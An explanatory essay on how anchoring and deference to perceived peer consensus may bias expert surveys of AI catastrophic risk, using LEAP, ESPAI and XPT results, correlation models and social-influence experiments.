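# Correcting expert surveys of AI risk for anchoring on perceived consensus

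## What AI risk surveys measure and why views of peers matter

Since about 2009, researchers have surveyed specialists in artificial intelligence about when machines will match human abilities and how likely such machines are to cause a catastrophe. Neither event has happened before, so there are no past frequencies to estimate from, and informed opinion is among the few things governments and newspapers have to go on. The survey results are widely reported. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, the most capable systems.

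An average of many opinions tends to be more accurate than a single one because people err in different directions and their errors cancel. This works only to the extent that people judge independently. AI researchers read many of the same papers and hear one another's estimates, so their answers may depend heavily on what they think everyone else would say. If so, two thousand answers represent far fewer than two thousand independent judgments, and averaging them won't remove a mistake that the field takes for granted. There are several methods for correcting this, most of which require asking each respondent to predict the others' answers.

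### Three surveys and their headline numbers

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. They answer new questions every month, as do members of the public and a group of superforecasters, who were highly accurate on short-range questions in past forecasting tournaments. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which is long for an opinion poll. The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results.

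The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is much larger and much quicker to fill in. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. For the 2023 round, the organizers wrote to around 20,000 people, every author they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The response rate was 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. A low rate matters most if worried people are more likely to answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers therefore paid respondents, sent many reminders, and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. The results of the 2024 round were still "coming soon" in October 2025 and do not appear to have come out since. In *Artificial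 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large expert survey.

The third instrument is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June through October 2022. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* counts 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The participants wrote forecasts, read one another's reasoning and tried to persuade one another, and the organizers paid them partly for predicting each other's forecasts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

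| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | The same, if progress up to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | AI authors | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | AI authors | Human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 10% |
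| ESPAI, 2023 | AI authors | AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The rows measure different things. LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years, which is far short of extinction. The XPT medians for a catastrophe of that size caused by AI were 12% for domain experts and about 2% for superforecasters. ESPAI's first two questions set no deadline, and their medians are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, yet it received the higher median. No individual gave contradictory answers, because Grace and colleagues gave the three wordings to different random groups, but the numbers are evidently rough.

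Every ESPAI respondent also divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. A 2019 survey with the same question produced a median of 2%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes that survey as the first to go back to earlier respondents.

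Combining LEAP's two conditional medians into one number requires a probability that progress will be rapid. The panel's best-known figure for this is 23%, which comes from its first survey. Murphy and colleagues asked panelists to forecast whether the panel itself would describe the state of AI in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid progress, and reported the average answer as the chance of a rapid-progress world. Readers objected that a forecast of what panelists will say is not a forecast of AI, and the Institute reworded both the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

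In LEAP's question about transformative AI, panelists also forecast their own panel's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, in which year. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and 2050 as the middle year if it happens, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with 2047 as the middle year. Headlines about "AGI by 2050" leave out the condition that the panel agrees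 before 2100. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that agreement, if it happens, comes by 2050 gives about a 40% chance by 2050. This is a rough estimate, because the two medians need not come from the same person.

ESPAI's date forecasts are older, from October 2023. Each respondent's answers gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2047, down from 2060 in the 2022 round. For machines that can do every occupation, it was 2116, down from 2164. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the answers are almost seventy years apart. Wording also affected answers to the first question. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for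 years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

### Why the answers cannot be scored soon

A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" too often finds out within weeks. Organizers can speed up this learning with a proper scoring rule, a payment rule under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating the probability they actually believe. Such a rule can be applied only once the outcome is known. Murphy and colleagues use proper scoring rules for LEAP's near-term questions, and they note that earlier surveys, including ESPAI, paid a flat fee for taking part.

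The outcomes of the headline questions won't be known for decades, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Even waiting until 2100 would not help much in judging which forecasts were better. Suppose one respondent puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a probability of 99% and the second gave it 90%, so the outcome favors the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which is very little evidence for settling a tenfold disagreement.

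Panelists get feedback on some questions sooner. In spring 2026, LEAP participants forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The medians of experts, superforecasters and the public all fell between three and four hours. While the survey was still open, and more than seven months before the deadline, the evaluation group METR published a measurement of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so that question may resolve within many panelists' careers. It is not known whether accuracy on such questions carries over to the large ones. Murphy and colleagues intend to study this, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved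 forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Peer influence is a bigger worry in surveys of AI extinction risk than in, say, election forecasting. When outcomes come in regularly, forecasters who copy a mistaken consensus do worse than those who don't, which gives the others a reason to revise their forecasts. Forecasts of AI extinction have no such regular check, so experts can copy one another without penalty, and a wrong estimate can persist for as long as people keep repeating it.

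### Independent impressions and perceived consensus

Suppose a computer-vision researcher is answering ESPAI. From her own evidence and reasoning, she would put the chance of extinction at 1%. This is her *independent impression*, the answer she would give before adjusting for anyone else's opinion. She also believes that a typical author at these conferences would say 10%. This is her *perceived consensus*, even though the actual median is 5%. Because she is modest about her own grasp of the subject, she moves her estimate toward theirs and answers 4%. This is her *all-things-considered view*, which also takes into account what she believes others think.

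If the organizers ask a respondent what the median respondent will say, and she writes down 10%, she has made a *meta-prediction*, a prediction of how other respondents will answer the same question. Her perceived consensus is a belief that can't be observed directly, so correction methods can use only the meta-prediction she wrote down.

*Shared information* is evidence that most respondents have in common, and a simple average counts it many times over. If thousands of respondents have seen the same charts of AI models improving with more computing power, their answers reflect that one body of evidence thousands of times. This can happen among people who never discuss risk with each other, but social ties make it more likely. About 42% of the XPT's experts, against 9% of its superforecasters, reported having attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which AI extinction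 is a standard topic. Different forecasting methods can also share information. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on computing trends have all shifted toward earlier dates for AGI, and they argue that agreement among independent methods strengthens the signal. That argument is sound if the methods are independent, but the agreement is weaker evidence if survey respondents follow the markets and traders read the surveys.

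AI Impacts looked separately at ESPAI respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence for AI Impacts' claim that committed worriers did not produce the headline figure, but it doesn't explain how people who had thought little about the question arrived at the same median as the whole sample. They may write 5% to mean "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out", or it may be roughly what they take their colleagues to think.

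### Three ways peers can enter an answer

The vision researcher's move from 1% to 4% was *reasoned deference*. She treated the opinions of others as evidence because some of them have studied the question longer than she has. This was rational and honest, and 4% may well be a better forecast than 1%. But if everyone defers to the same perceived consensus, the survey average suffers because that consensus is counted once for every respondent.

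*Anchoring* on a number one has seen is less deliberate. People remember the figure, and their estimates shift toward it whether or not they regard its source as an authority. Respondents can easily come across such figures in the news or through the surveys themselves. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave one in September 2026. LEAP's organizers report results back to panelists, who can compare their own forecasts with the group's, and ESPAI's invitation links to earlier rounds.

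Grace and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how much estimates of small probabilities can change. College graduates who saw example odds of rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower than graduates who answered without them. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the XPT announcement, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views. Another commenter replied that the effect could be much smaller and still matter. The experiment tested only example odds, so it does not show that colleagues' opinions influence estimates in the same way.

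The remaining route is *reluctance to look extreme*, where respondents report a different view from the one they hold. A researcher who privately believes the risk is 40% may write 10% to avoid seeming like a crank, and one who believes it is one in a million may write 1% because respected colleagues have signed public warnings. Confidentiality weakens this motive, though people may still try to sound reasonable out of habit. Murphy and colleagues raise a related concern, that respondents may use a survey to express what they want to happen instead of what they expect.

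An answer of 4% fits all three accounts, and the remedy depends on which one is true. The reluctant respondent is withholding her real estimate, so a payment for honesty could draw it out. The payment would have to work without a known outcome, as in the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate meta-predictions and answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. Paying for honesty would not change the deferring respondent's answer, because she already believes 4%. For her, the organizers can ask for the independent impression as a separate question, or they can correct the average afterward by moving it away from the average meta-prediction, which is the idea behind pivoting.

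Anchoring is the hardest of the three to undo. An anchored respondent is sincere, so paying her to be honest doesn't help. Asking for her independent impression may produce the same anchored number, because she may not know what she would have thought had she never seen the figure. A correction based on meta-predictions helps only if the number that influenced her is also the number she expects from her peers. The 10% in the CBS headline, for example, came from one researcher at one company. A respondent could be anchored by it while believing that most of the field would say 2%, and her meta-prediction would then be misleading about the source of the error. The organizers' best chance of preventing that kind of influence is to control which numbers respondents see with the invitation and to collect answers before publishing anyone else's.

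## How a guess about peers changes the average answer

The vision researcher who answered 4% had moved a third of the way from her independent impression of 1% to her perceived consensus of 10%. A simple model applies the same arithmetic to every respondent:

answer = (1 − λ) × independent impression + λ × perceived consensus

Lambda (λ) is the weight a respondent gives to what she thinks her peers believe. At λ = 0 she ignores them, and at λ = 1 she repeats the perceived consensus. The vision researcher's λ is 1/3. The model covers reasoned deference, anchoring and reluctance to look extreme, because the arithmetic is the same whatever a respondent's reason for moving toward the perceived consensus.

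If everyone has the same λ, the formula also holds for averages. Suppose that impressions average 2%, that respondents on average expect the typical peer to say 8%, and that λ is 0.5. The survey average is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8% = 5%. Respondents' mistaken belief about one another added three percentage points to the 2% that their own evidence supported. In general, the added amount is λ × (perceived consensus − average impression). This amount doesn't depend on the number of respondents, so surveying 10,000 people instead of 100 reduces the random scatter around 5% but doesn't bring the average closer to 2%.

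Deference doesn't distort the average if people guess their peers' impressions correctly. If the average impression and the perceived consensus are both 2%, the survey average is 2% for any λ. The three-point difference is measured from the average impression, which may itself be wrong. If the true risk were 8%, the mistaken belief about peers would have moved the survey average closer to it.

The model is rough in other ways. Surveys of AI risk usually report medians, but the formula is exact for medians only under extra assumptions. People may also think about small probabilities in ratios. The midpoint between 2% and 8% is 5% on an ordinary scale, but about 4% on a scale where each equal step multiplies the odds by the same amount.

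### Correlated errors and effective sample size

Shared information can make errors correlate even if λ is zero. Suppose respondents' errors would average out to zero over many different questions, but on any one question they tend to fall on the same side of the truth. Write σ² for the variance of one person's error (the average squared error) and ρ for the correlation between any two people's errors. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the average of n such answers:

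variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

An average of independent answers has variance σ² divided by their number. Equating the two gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For ESPAI's 2,778 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 2,778/278.7, or about ten. More respondents would hardly help, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten in this case.

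| Survey | Respondents | Effective size if ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| LEAP experts | 339 | 77 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| XPT experts | 80 | 45 | 9.0 | 3.2 |

ESPAI has eight times as many respondents as LEAP, but if the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.1, it provides almost no more information. Each person's error has a private part, which averaging removes, and a part shared with everyone else. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the shared part as a loss that stays the same however many experts join. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same expression for experts who state probabilities, where it gives the strength of the evidence in their combined forecast as a multiple of one expert's. Clemen and Winkler (1985),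 in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

An error that all respondents share shifts their answers together, so it does not show up in the spread of answers within a survey. An ordinary margin of error is computed from that spread, so it covers only the errors that vary from one respondent to another. With 2,778 respondents and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, it would be too small by a factor of about 18.

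Measuring the correlation requires questions with known answers. Cooke and Kallen used such questions from formal expert panels and noted whether each expert's median estimate was above or below the true value. In one panel, every expert's errors were positively correlated with the others'. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine AI models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 pairs, each already labeled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their majority vote did no better than the best single model. Nobody can measure the correlation for ESPAI's extinction questions, so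 the 0.1 above is only an illustration.

Modest deference would be enough to correlate people's errors. Suppose that their impressions are independent, that everyone perceives the same consensus, and that this figure is about as unreliable as one person's impression. Let λ, the weight each person gives the perceived consensus, be 0.25. If the variance of one impression is 1, the variance of an answer is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The shared figure contributes 0.0625 of this, or a tenth, so the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1.

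### When each survey influences the next

ESPAI's respondents can look up earlier results before they answer. Suppose each published average becomes the perceived consensus of the next round, while impressions stay at 2%. In the first round, respondents expect their peers to answer 8%, and the average is 5%. In the second, they expect 5% and the average is 3.5%, and in the third the average is 2.75%. Each round multiplies the distortion by λ, which is one half here. The distortion shrinks more slowly when respondents defer more to their peers. With λ = 0.8, it starts at 4.8 points and is still about 2.5 points in the fourth round.

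The correction depends on where respondents get their idea of the consensus. If they take it from a few prominent researchers who keep saying 8% in interviews, every survey will average 5%, and publishing that average won't change later ones. If their perceived consensus is halfway between the last published average and that 8%, the survey average will settle at 4%.

Impressions may also change between rounds, because a respondent may forget her original one and start from her last answer instead. If all respondents do this after a round that averages 5%, their starting points and the published consensus will both average 5%. The average answer will then stay at 5%, and later rounds won't reveal the original 2%.

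ESPAI's median for an extremely bad long-run outcome has stayed the same across surveys. A shrinking distortion would normally make the median drift, so its stability suggests that the distortion is either very small or persistent. We can't tell which from the medians alone.

### Why a correlation does not show anchoring

Organizers could ask respondents for both their own answer and a guess at their peers' answers, then check whether people who expect high answers from their peers also give high answers. They very probably would, but this wouldn't show that the guesses influenced the answers, because a person's own view can also shape her guess about everyone else.

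The *false consensus effect* is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed estimated that 62% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated that 33% would.

Robyn Dawes argued in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* (1989) that such a difference can be rational. A student who knows nothing else about her peers' willingness still has one relevant observation, her own decision. Suppose she began by treating every possible share of students who would agree, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. Her best estimate of that share is then (number who agreed + 1) / (number observed + 2). This is 2/3 if she agreed and 1/3 if she refused,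 close to the estimates that Ross and his colleagues recorded.

On this view, people make a mistake only if they give their own response more weight than a randomly chosen peer's. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994) that participants' estimates did depend more on their own response than on another person's. The bias remained even when participants learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same response. So projection is partly sound inference and partly bias, and either one makes answers and meta-predictions correlate even if λ is zero.

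The right correction depends on whether respondents deferred to their peers or projected their own views onto them. Suppose one researcher answers 4% and expects 6% from her peers, while another answers 10% and expects 10%. If both deferred with λ = 0.5, their independent impressions were 2% and 10%, and the survey average of 7% should have been 6%. If both only projected, 7% was already the correct average, and a correction would introduce an error. The two figures could also have a common cause. A researcher in a laboratory where many people are worried about AI risk hears more arguments for concern, so her answer and her meta-prediction may both be high even though neither influenced the other.

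Even if we were certain that experts defer to their peers, we would need to know how strongly they defer to correct the average. With a survey average of 5% and an average meta-prediction of 8%, a λ of 0.25 implies that impressions averaged 4%, while a λ of 0.6 implies that they averaged 0.5%.

Random assignment would help separate these explanations. Organizers could tell half the respondents that the median answer to ESPAI's question about extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2023, and tell the other half that the mean was 9%. Both statements are true, so the experiment would need no deception. Everyone would then give their own answer and a meta-prediction. If the second group's meta-predictions were three points higher and its own answers one point higher, the estimate of λ would be 1/3. Projection and common causes could not explain the difference, because the figures were assigned at random.

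But the 9% might shift answers as a plain anchor, without changing what anyone thinks their peers believe. Showing another group the same number attached to something irrelevant would show how much of the shift comes from the number alone. The experiment would also have to be large. If answers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 3,500 people in each group, more than took part in all of ESPAI's 2023 round.

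Randomizing the order of the questions is easier. Half the respondents would predict their peers' answers first, and the other half would give their own first. If predicting first moves people's answers toward their predictions, thinking about peers has some influence. Finding no shift would prove little, because a researcher who absorbed the consensus years ago would give the same answer in either order. The comparison also shows whether stating their own view first makes people project it more onto their peers.

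### Experiments on social influence

Two well-known experiments used random assignment on questions with known answers, and they seem at first to disagree. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student gave five successive estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. On two questions the students saw nothing of each other's estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everybody's estimates. They were paid only for accuracy, so conforming for its own sake earned them nothing.

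When students saw others' estimates, the spread of answers within each group narrowed greatly, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The students also became more confident, and the true value ended up nearer the edge of their range of answers, so someone consulting the group would have found close agreement around a wrong number. These changes were almost absent when students had no information about others' estimates.

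The averages that students saw were often misleading because a few huge guesses inflated them. For the murder question, the true number was 198 and the median first estimate was 170, but the mean was 838. Most students had guessed too low, so the inflated averages pulled their estimates in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues attribute a slight decline in group error to this coincidence. In the λ model, this is a case where the perceived consensus is wrong but moves estimates toward the truth.

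Students' first estimates seemed to vary less when they knew that the group would later receive information about those estimates. This is closer to the situation of a survey respondent, who sees nobody else's answer. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected to feel uneasy about standing far apart from the rest. The researchers did not set out to test this, and most of the difference came from the crime questions, so it is only a hint that anticipating one's peers can be enough to change an answer.

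*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger experiment, with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of people wearing hats. They worked in groups of 40 and answered three times. In 13 groups, everyone saw the average answer of four neighbors between rounds. In another 13, one person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's answer. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

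In the groups with equal connections, the spread fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group mean fell by about 10%, with declines in 12 of the 13 groups. The control groups' spread and individual errors fell by only about 3%, and their means did not become significantly more accurate. The equally connected groups improved because people with better first estimates revised them less, so the group mean moved toward their answers.

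In the groups built around one person, the mean moved toward that person's estimate, even though the person was an ordinary participant chosen at random. The group's error fell by 43% when the central estimate lay in the direction of the truth, and rose by about a fifth when it lay in the other direction.

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In his dissertation, Becker (2018) used simulations to argue that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size, and cited a reanalysis by Farrell in which the Zurich students' individual errors fell. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the result depends on the combination of how concentrated influence is and how the first estimates are distributed,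 so neither experiment supports a general rule.

The 2017 experiment also gives a measurement of λ. In a little over 80% of revisions, people ended up between their own previous answer and their neighbors' average. Among these, the average weight on the neighbors was 0.37 in the first revision and 0.26 in the second. These people saw a real average and were guessing about sweets and hats, so the figures are weak evidence about AI researchers who have only an idea of what their colleagues think. But they show that a λ of a quarter or a third is plausible.

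The favorable result is unlikely to apply to forecasts of extinction. It depended on accurate people sticking to their answers, and it is unclear how an AI researcher could tell that her estimate of extinction risk is one of the better ones. If researchers infer the consensus from a few famous people, their field also resembles the groups with one central person more than the groups with equal connections.

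### Better individual answers, a less informative average

None of this makes it foolish for an individual to defer. Suppose again that a respondent's impression and the perceived consensus are equally unreliable, and that their errors are independent. Giving each a weight of one half cuts the variance of her error in half. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, derive the best weight in general:

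best weight on the group = own error variance / (own error variance + group's error variance)

This is always above zero. Even an expert who is far more accurate than the group gains something by moving slightly toward it.

If all 2,778 ESPAI respondents followed this advice, using the same consensus figure, each person's typical error would fall by about 29%, but the survey average would get much worse. It would contain half of any error in the consensus figure, however many people responded. If the respondents' own impressions were independent, deferring would reduce the precision of the average from that of 2,778 impressions to that of about four.

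Pilgrim and Becker explain how both changes can occur together. Measured in squared errors, the average individual's error always equals the error of the group mean plus the variance of the answers. When people influence one another, therefore:

change in individual error = change in group error + change in variance

Influence usually reduces the variance of estimates, so individuals can improve while the group mean gets worse, provided the mean worsens by less than the variance falls. Pilgrim and Becker checked this against six earlier datasets, including those from the two experiments above. The variance fell in 90% of 2,236 trials. People who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse. This held even when the group mean worsened, except in groups with one central person, where revising was then no better than chance. The most accurate participants improved about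 as often as the least accurate.

A minister who can consult only one researcher should want that researcher's all-things-considered view, including any adjustment for what peers think. An organizer averaging thousands of answers has reason to prefer independent impressions. That reason is weaker for respondents who have barely considered the question, because their impressions may rest on a few headlines. Deferring to specialists could bring better evidence into the survey, but only if these respondents know what the specialists think.

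## Do AI forecasters follow what they think their peers believe?

Nobody appears to have shown different survey figures to randomly assigned groups of AI researchers and compared their answers. The evidence comes from an informal survey of forum users, a public poll, the XPT and a subgroup of ESPAI's respondents. Much of it concerns influences other than perceived consensus, such as the opinion of one admired forecaster or a number printed near the question.

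### Whom forecasters say they follow

In October 2022, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, complained that many people quoted a date for advanced AI but few had worked one out. According to the post, people seemed to be treating one another's dates as independent impressions when all of them might come from the same ten people. The post asked readers to fill in a short survey, and *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) gives the results. The 91 respondents, users of the EA Forum and the related site LessWrong, ranked the three people they deferred to most.

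Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report forecasting transformative AI from the computing power it might require. Both answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below these four. Giving more points for a first choice than for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

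The organizers grouped Cotra, her report, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so a respondent who consults all three people may be consulting something closer to one source. Even when sources are fully independent, the average forecast is less informative if many respondents follow the same one. Suppose everyone repeated the forecast of the person they follow, and half of them followed the same person. If the people they followed were independent and equally reliable, the average would be worth fewer than four independent forecasts, however many people answered.

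The survey can't show how far respondents went in this direction. Anyone could take part, and the organizers doubted that the sample represented even the forums' own users, let alone the thousands of conference authors in ESPAI. They also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave each source, so someone who named Cotra second might have moved their forecast date by one year or by twenty.

The word "defer" was also ambiguous. Someone who has read Cotra's report and accepts its reasoning could call their date either deference or an independent impression. A commenter on the original post argued that people are bad at telling the two apart. They hear technical reasons for a date and think they are weighing them, when they are mostly trusting the speaker. A commenter on the results suspected that, even in an anonymous survey, people had claimed independent views because such views are admired,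 and suggested describing the results as "Who do people claim to defer to?"

If both commenters are right, there is more deference on these forums than the survey shows. But deferring to Cotra is different from following a perceived consensus, since people can defer to her without thinking that most others agree with her. One commenter noted that two sources that do report typical opinion received less deference than expected: Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, and the ESPAI surveys themselves.

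Another commenter recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain capability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of them traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so all of their opinions may have rested on his. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the people who deferred to him still had a misleading impression of how much support the forecast had.

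Some forecasters try to break such chains by reporting views that depend less on other people's opinions. In an online discussion of AI timelines, one forecaster put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The forecaster said these numbers were deliberately closer to an independent impression than to an all-things-considered view, "to avoid deference cascades," and that including other people's opinions would have made the forecast somewhat wider and the median date later. The forecaster added that the two views were hard to separate fully, because the independent impression also came from talking to many people.

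This habit helps readers who know about it, but it complicates surveys. If some respondents report independent impressions and others report all-things-considered views, the average mixes two quantities. A correction that assumes everyone defers equally would then adjust the answers of people who had already removed the deference. Asking each respondent for both numbers would avoid the problem, at least for those who can tell them apart.

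### A poll that quoted the experts' 5%

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closer to an experiment. In the poll's main round, about 500 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven short passages and gave a second estimate. Ten passages argued that AI is dangerous. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

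One of the ten arguments appealed to expert opinion and gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. It did worst at raising people's estimates. This surprised AI Impacts, because advocates constantly use that argument in public. A commenter suggested that people had started with numbers higher than they really believed, then shifted toward the 5% they had just read.

This is arithmetically plausible. Before reading anything, respondents gave a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so most would have had to lower their estimates to reach the experts' 5%. If readers gave the experts' figure a weight of only one tenth, the mean would fall by 1.9 percentage points, more than cancelling the average rise of about 1.3 points across the ten arguments.

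The poll is too noisy to confirm it, however. With eleven passages, only about 45 people would have read each one. Across the round, 65% of respondents repeated their first answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. For a typical passage, that means nine people raising their answer and seven lowering it. Some passage had to come last, and a few different answers could have changed the ranking.

Many of the recorded changes may also have little to do with the content of the passages. The control passage, which was about music, did better than two of the real arguments at raising estimates, and respondents rated it the third most compelling of all. One participant rated an argument quite compelling (four out of five) and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same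 number twice.

Respondents did pay attention to what they read, though. In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise.

AI Impacts published the raw data, which could be used to test the commenter's explanation further. If people moved toward 5%, estimates that started below it should have risen and those that started above it should have fallen. But a high first answer is often partly random error, so the second tends to be lower whatever the person reads in between. Readers of the expert argument should therefore be compared with people who gave similar first answers but read a different passage. About 45 people read the expert argument, and few of them would have started below 5%, so even this test might be inconclusive.

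A clear result also might not apply to ESPAI. Members of the public who adopt an expert estimate are deferring to people they think know more, and may have no idea what other members of the public believe. An AI researcher's peers are the experts, and she may trust them more than the public does because she knows them, or less because she knows how little time they have spent on the question.

### The estimates in the XPT briefing

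Participants in the XPT received background documents that listed earlier estimates of the risk from AI. One critic counted seven estimates, of which four were 5% and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the critic suspected that they had been afraid to give numbers far from the ones they were shown.

Some participants' recollections fit this. One, who had put the risk at 22%, thought many others saw the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the pessimists' position and did not want to look even crazier by going above it. Another recalled that some members deferred to the literature or to group averages. Others, perhaps an eighth of the group, borrowed the structure of an earlier forecast by the researcher Joe Carlsmith and filled in their own numbers.

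But the superforecasters worked with the same background documents, and their median was 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts'. The critic replied that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors and would have noticed that most of the listed estimates came from effective altruists. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any result near 5% can be attributed to anchoring and any result far from it to resistance.

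The spread of the experts' forecasts is also hard to reconcile with strong anchoring. Apart from two much lower answers, the 29 AI experts' estimates ranged fairly evenly from about 0.1% to near certainty. If the experts had anchored strongly on 5%, more of their answers should have been close to it. Weaker anchoring could still have moved the median while leaving the range wide, especially since the group was small enough for a few people to change the median.

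A shared background could produce the same numbers without any anchoring. The experts came disproportionately from effective altruist circles, and according to the critic, most of the estimates in the briefing did too. Everyone in the tournament received the documents, so there is no comparison group that answered without them. Withholding the list from a random half of the participants would have created one.

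Even if the list did influence people, they may have remembered 5% simply as a number, without taking it for their peers' view.

### Lightning, presidents and one in 30 million

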